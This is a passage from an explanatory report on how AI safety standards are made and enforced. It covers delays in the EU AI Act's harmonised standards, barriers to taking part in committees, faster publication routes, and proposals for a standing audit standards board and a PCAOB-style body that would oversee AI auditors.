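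Delay matters more when a law relies on the standard. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards for the AI Act at the European Commission's request. If the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. Without such a standard, the company has to show compliance in its own way, and a regulator may disagree.

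| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21 |
| 2023 | The Commission makes its first formal request for AI standards |
| 2025 | The Commission replaces the request to match the final AI Act |
| August 2025 | Original target for the standards |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC explain emergency measures to speed up the work |
| 2026 | New target for the first standards, with the Commission's review to follow |

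In April 2025, Euronews (2025) reported the new target and a statement that the Commission might consider temporary alternatives. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission must still check that a standard reflects the law after it is published. Legislators have since postponed most of the high-risk duties to December 2027, which gives the committee more time but delays protection for the public.

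In a newsletter on the delay, adamleonsmith blames the size of the task, the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and requests for standards in areas with no established state of the art. Other European standards have also run late. Manufacturers waited until 2025 for a harmonised standard on certain cybersecurity duties for radio equipment, and the revision of a standard for cement, which adamleonsmith suggests may be a little easier to standardise than AI, has lasted more than a decade.

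The emergency measures may speed up publication by lowering the quality of standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if national bodies approve a draft at the enquiry stage, the standard can be published without the usual formal vote. JTC 21 will deal with the comments in the next version. A national body could therefore point out a real mistake in the autumn, and the standard could still be published with that mistake, leaving companies to build products to it until a revision comes out. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

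Even if these standards had been on time, they would not have covered the models behind general assistants, because the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, it relied on a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted in about ten months, with comments from companies, academics and civil society. The Code was much faster to produce, but it left developers to set many of the thresholds.

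### Who can afford to take part

ISO, IEC and IEEE do not pay the experts who write their standards. Someone who spends one day a week on a three-year project gives it about 140 working days. At €600 a day, that costs an employer €84,000 before travel, and some national standards bodies also charge for a committee seat. A charity that helps rejected job applicants may struggle to send one person, while a large AI developer can send several people to several working groups.

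For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, paying particular attention to startups and smaller firms. The researchers call harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the AI Act. Small firms therefore have a lot to lose from a bad standard, but they also have the fewest staff to spare for improving it.

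The work is also difficult to follow from outside. According to an article from the AI Standards Hub, getting a clear picture used to require access to committee meetings or piecing together fragments of minutes and draft work programmes. Its writer built a public website to track the European standards.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the European committee's work. The group had earlier asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, but the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them, so the public cannot check how far the complaint is justified.

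In its response to the Ombudsman, the European Commission described standard-setting as a private activity based on consensus, in which its officials observe and advise but don't write the text. As safeguards, it said that seven officials were registered as observers, about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they include smaller firms and civil society. These checks can stop a standard that contradicts the law, but they are less likely to catch one that satisfies the law with the weakest test a company would accept.

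On 27 November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Publishing committee members' affiliations would be an easy first step, but developers' staff would still often know the most about how the systems work and have the most to gain from lenient rules.

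### Publishing sooner, with less agreement

Committees can save time by publishing a technical specification instead of a full international standard. ISO and IEC use these specifications when a subject is still developing or when members can't yet agree on a full standard. A specification can skip the enquiry stage, and the committee reviews it within three years. IEEE similarly publishes trial-use standards for a limited period to gather comments.

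SC 42 already uses this route for much of its work on testing, including ISO/IEC 42119-8. That project is still in preparation eighteen months after the vote on its proposal closed, so the shorter route can still be slow. It also gives fewer people outside the committee a chance to object before publication. Customers may overlook the "TS" in front of the number and trust a provisional document as much as a settled one.

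### Requirements that stay, tests that change

A committee could also separate the parts of a standard that should change slowly from those that need frequent updates. The main text might require a developer to test each release for stated dangers, report the margin of error and suspend its certificate after a material change. An annex would list the current tests, the number of trials and the pass marks, and a small group could replace it every few months without reopening the main text.

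ISO has a precedent in ISO 4217, its standard for currency codes. A maintenance agency run by the Swiss company SIX can add a new currency's code without waiting for a new edition. One of Ojewale and colleagues' interviewees, at a large technology company, wanted AI rules similarly divided into a legal minimum that firms "must" meet, precise technical ways they "should" meet it, and best practices they "could" adopt.

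But adding a currency code is rarely controversial, and nobody's product fails because of it. In an AI standard, whoever controls the annex would control most of what is required in practice. A company that lost an argument over the main text could try again over the pass mark, in a smaller group with less publicity. Frequent changes would also make it harder to compare this year's results with last year's, unless auditors ran the old and new tests side by side.

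European law creates another obstacle. The Commission has to check a harmonised standard before citing it, so it would probably have to check each new annex too. A committee could replace its tests in three months and then might wait longer than that for the new ones to take legal effect. Legislators could let the Commission approve the updating procedure once, much as the FDA approves a change plan, but that would mean trusting the annex group with decisions that have legal consequences.

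### A standing board for audit standards

Some researchers doubt that a time-limited committee project can work for AI. Manheim, Martin and colleagues argued in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that creating auditing standards was "actively harmful" because it multiplied inconsistent standards that people ignored. In the 2025 journal version, they made the milder claim that current approaches "can be" harmful.

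Their case against static standards goes beyond slow committees. Larger models can gain abilities that nobody thought to test for. People also find new ways to use a model that hasn't changed. Text-only models seemed unable to carry out projects with many steps until early 2023, when AutoGPT and similar programs connected several copies of a model to work on a plan. A model's surroundings change as well, so a model that writes code might become more dangerous when somebody releases a better tool for biological design.

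Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board that would keep revising its guidance. Developers, auditors, regulators and the public, including people harmed by AI systems, would take part. The board would rely mainly on principles, such as being open about how a company trained its model, and issue adaptable rules for applying them. It might have separate protocols for the AI system, the company's governance and particular uses, with stricter standards for using AI to design dental implants than to design objects in a game.

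They also want auditors to report the problems they find even if the developer has since fixed them. A developer that submits an unsafe model and repairs it during the audit has still shown that its own checks missed the danger. Customers would never learn this from a certificate that records only the final result.

One of their models is the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets American accounting rules and issues guidance when new questions arise. But a permanent board can be slow too. FASB and its international counterpart took from 2002 to 2014 to issue a joint standard on when companies may count a sale as revenue. A board would be faster than a committee only if it had full-time staff and the power to decide without waiting for everyone to agree.

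A drawback of principles is that they leave more to the auditor's judgement. In the EU's platform audits, for example, each company set its own number for what counted as "timely" under the rules. Manheim and colleagues accept that some minimum rules are necessary. Another objection is that the board would add one more set of documents to those they already complain about, unless ISO, IEEE and regulators agreed to follow the board. Manheim and colleagues leave its funding and structure to a coalition that includes AI companies, and concede that a board wouldn't by itself prevent industry from capturing the process.

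### An auditor of auditors

A good standard is of little use if the auditor applies it badly. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to address this problem in US financial auditing. FASB writes the rules for companies' accounts, and the PCAOB inspects the firms that audit those accounts.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for frontier AI. It would set baseline standards for auditors, accredit them, check their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation for serious violations. A government would give final approval to its standards. The body could pay higher salaries than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. Farley and Lansang (2025) also draw on financial auditing to argue for compulsory AI audits by professionals under government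 oversight.

The most useful power might be to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Nobody has done this for METR's assessment of Anthropic. Repeating one audit in ten, chosen at random, would raise the total cost by only about a tenth, and no auditor would know in advance whether their work would be checked. Developers would probably object more to showing their secrets to a second team than to the added cost.

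Part of this system already exists in ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for bodies that certify AI management systems. BSI (2025), the British standards body, presented the rules as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. Extending that system to audits of models would be quicker than founding a new institution. But an accreditation body that has never tested a frontier model would be poorly placed to judge whether an auditor had tested one well.

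To guard against capture, Brundage and colleagues suggest several sources of funding, a board with many members from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and a say for several governments in appointing and removing board members. Involving several governments would make the body harder for any one country to control, but it could also bring back the slow negotiations between national delegations that the new body was supposed to avoid.
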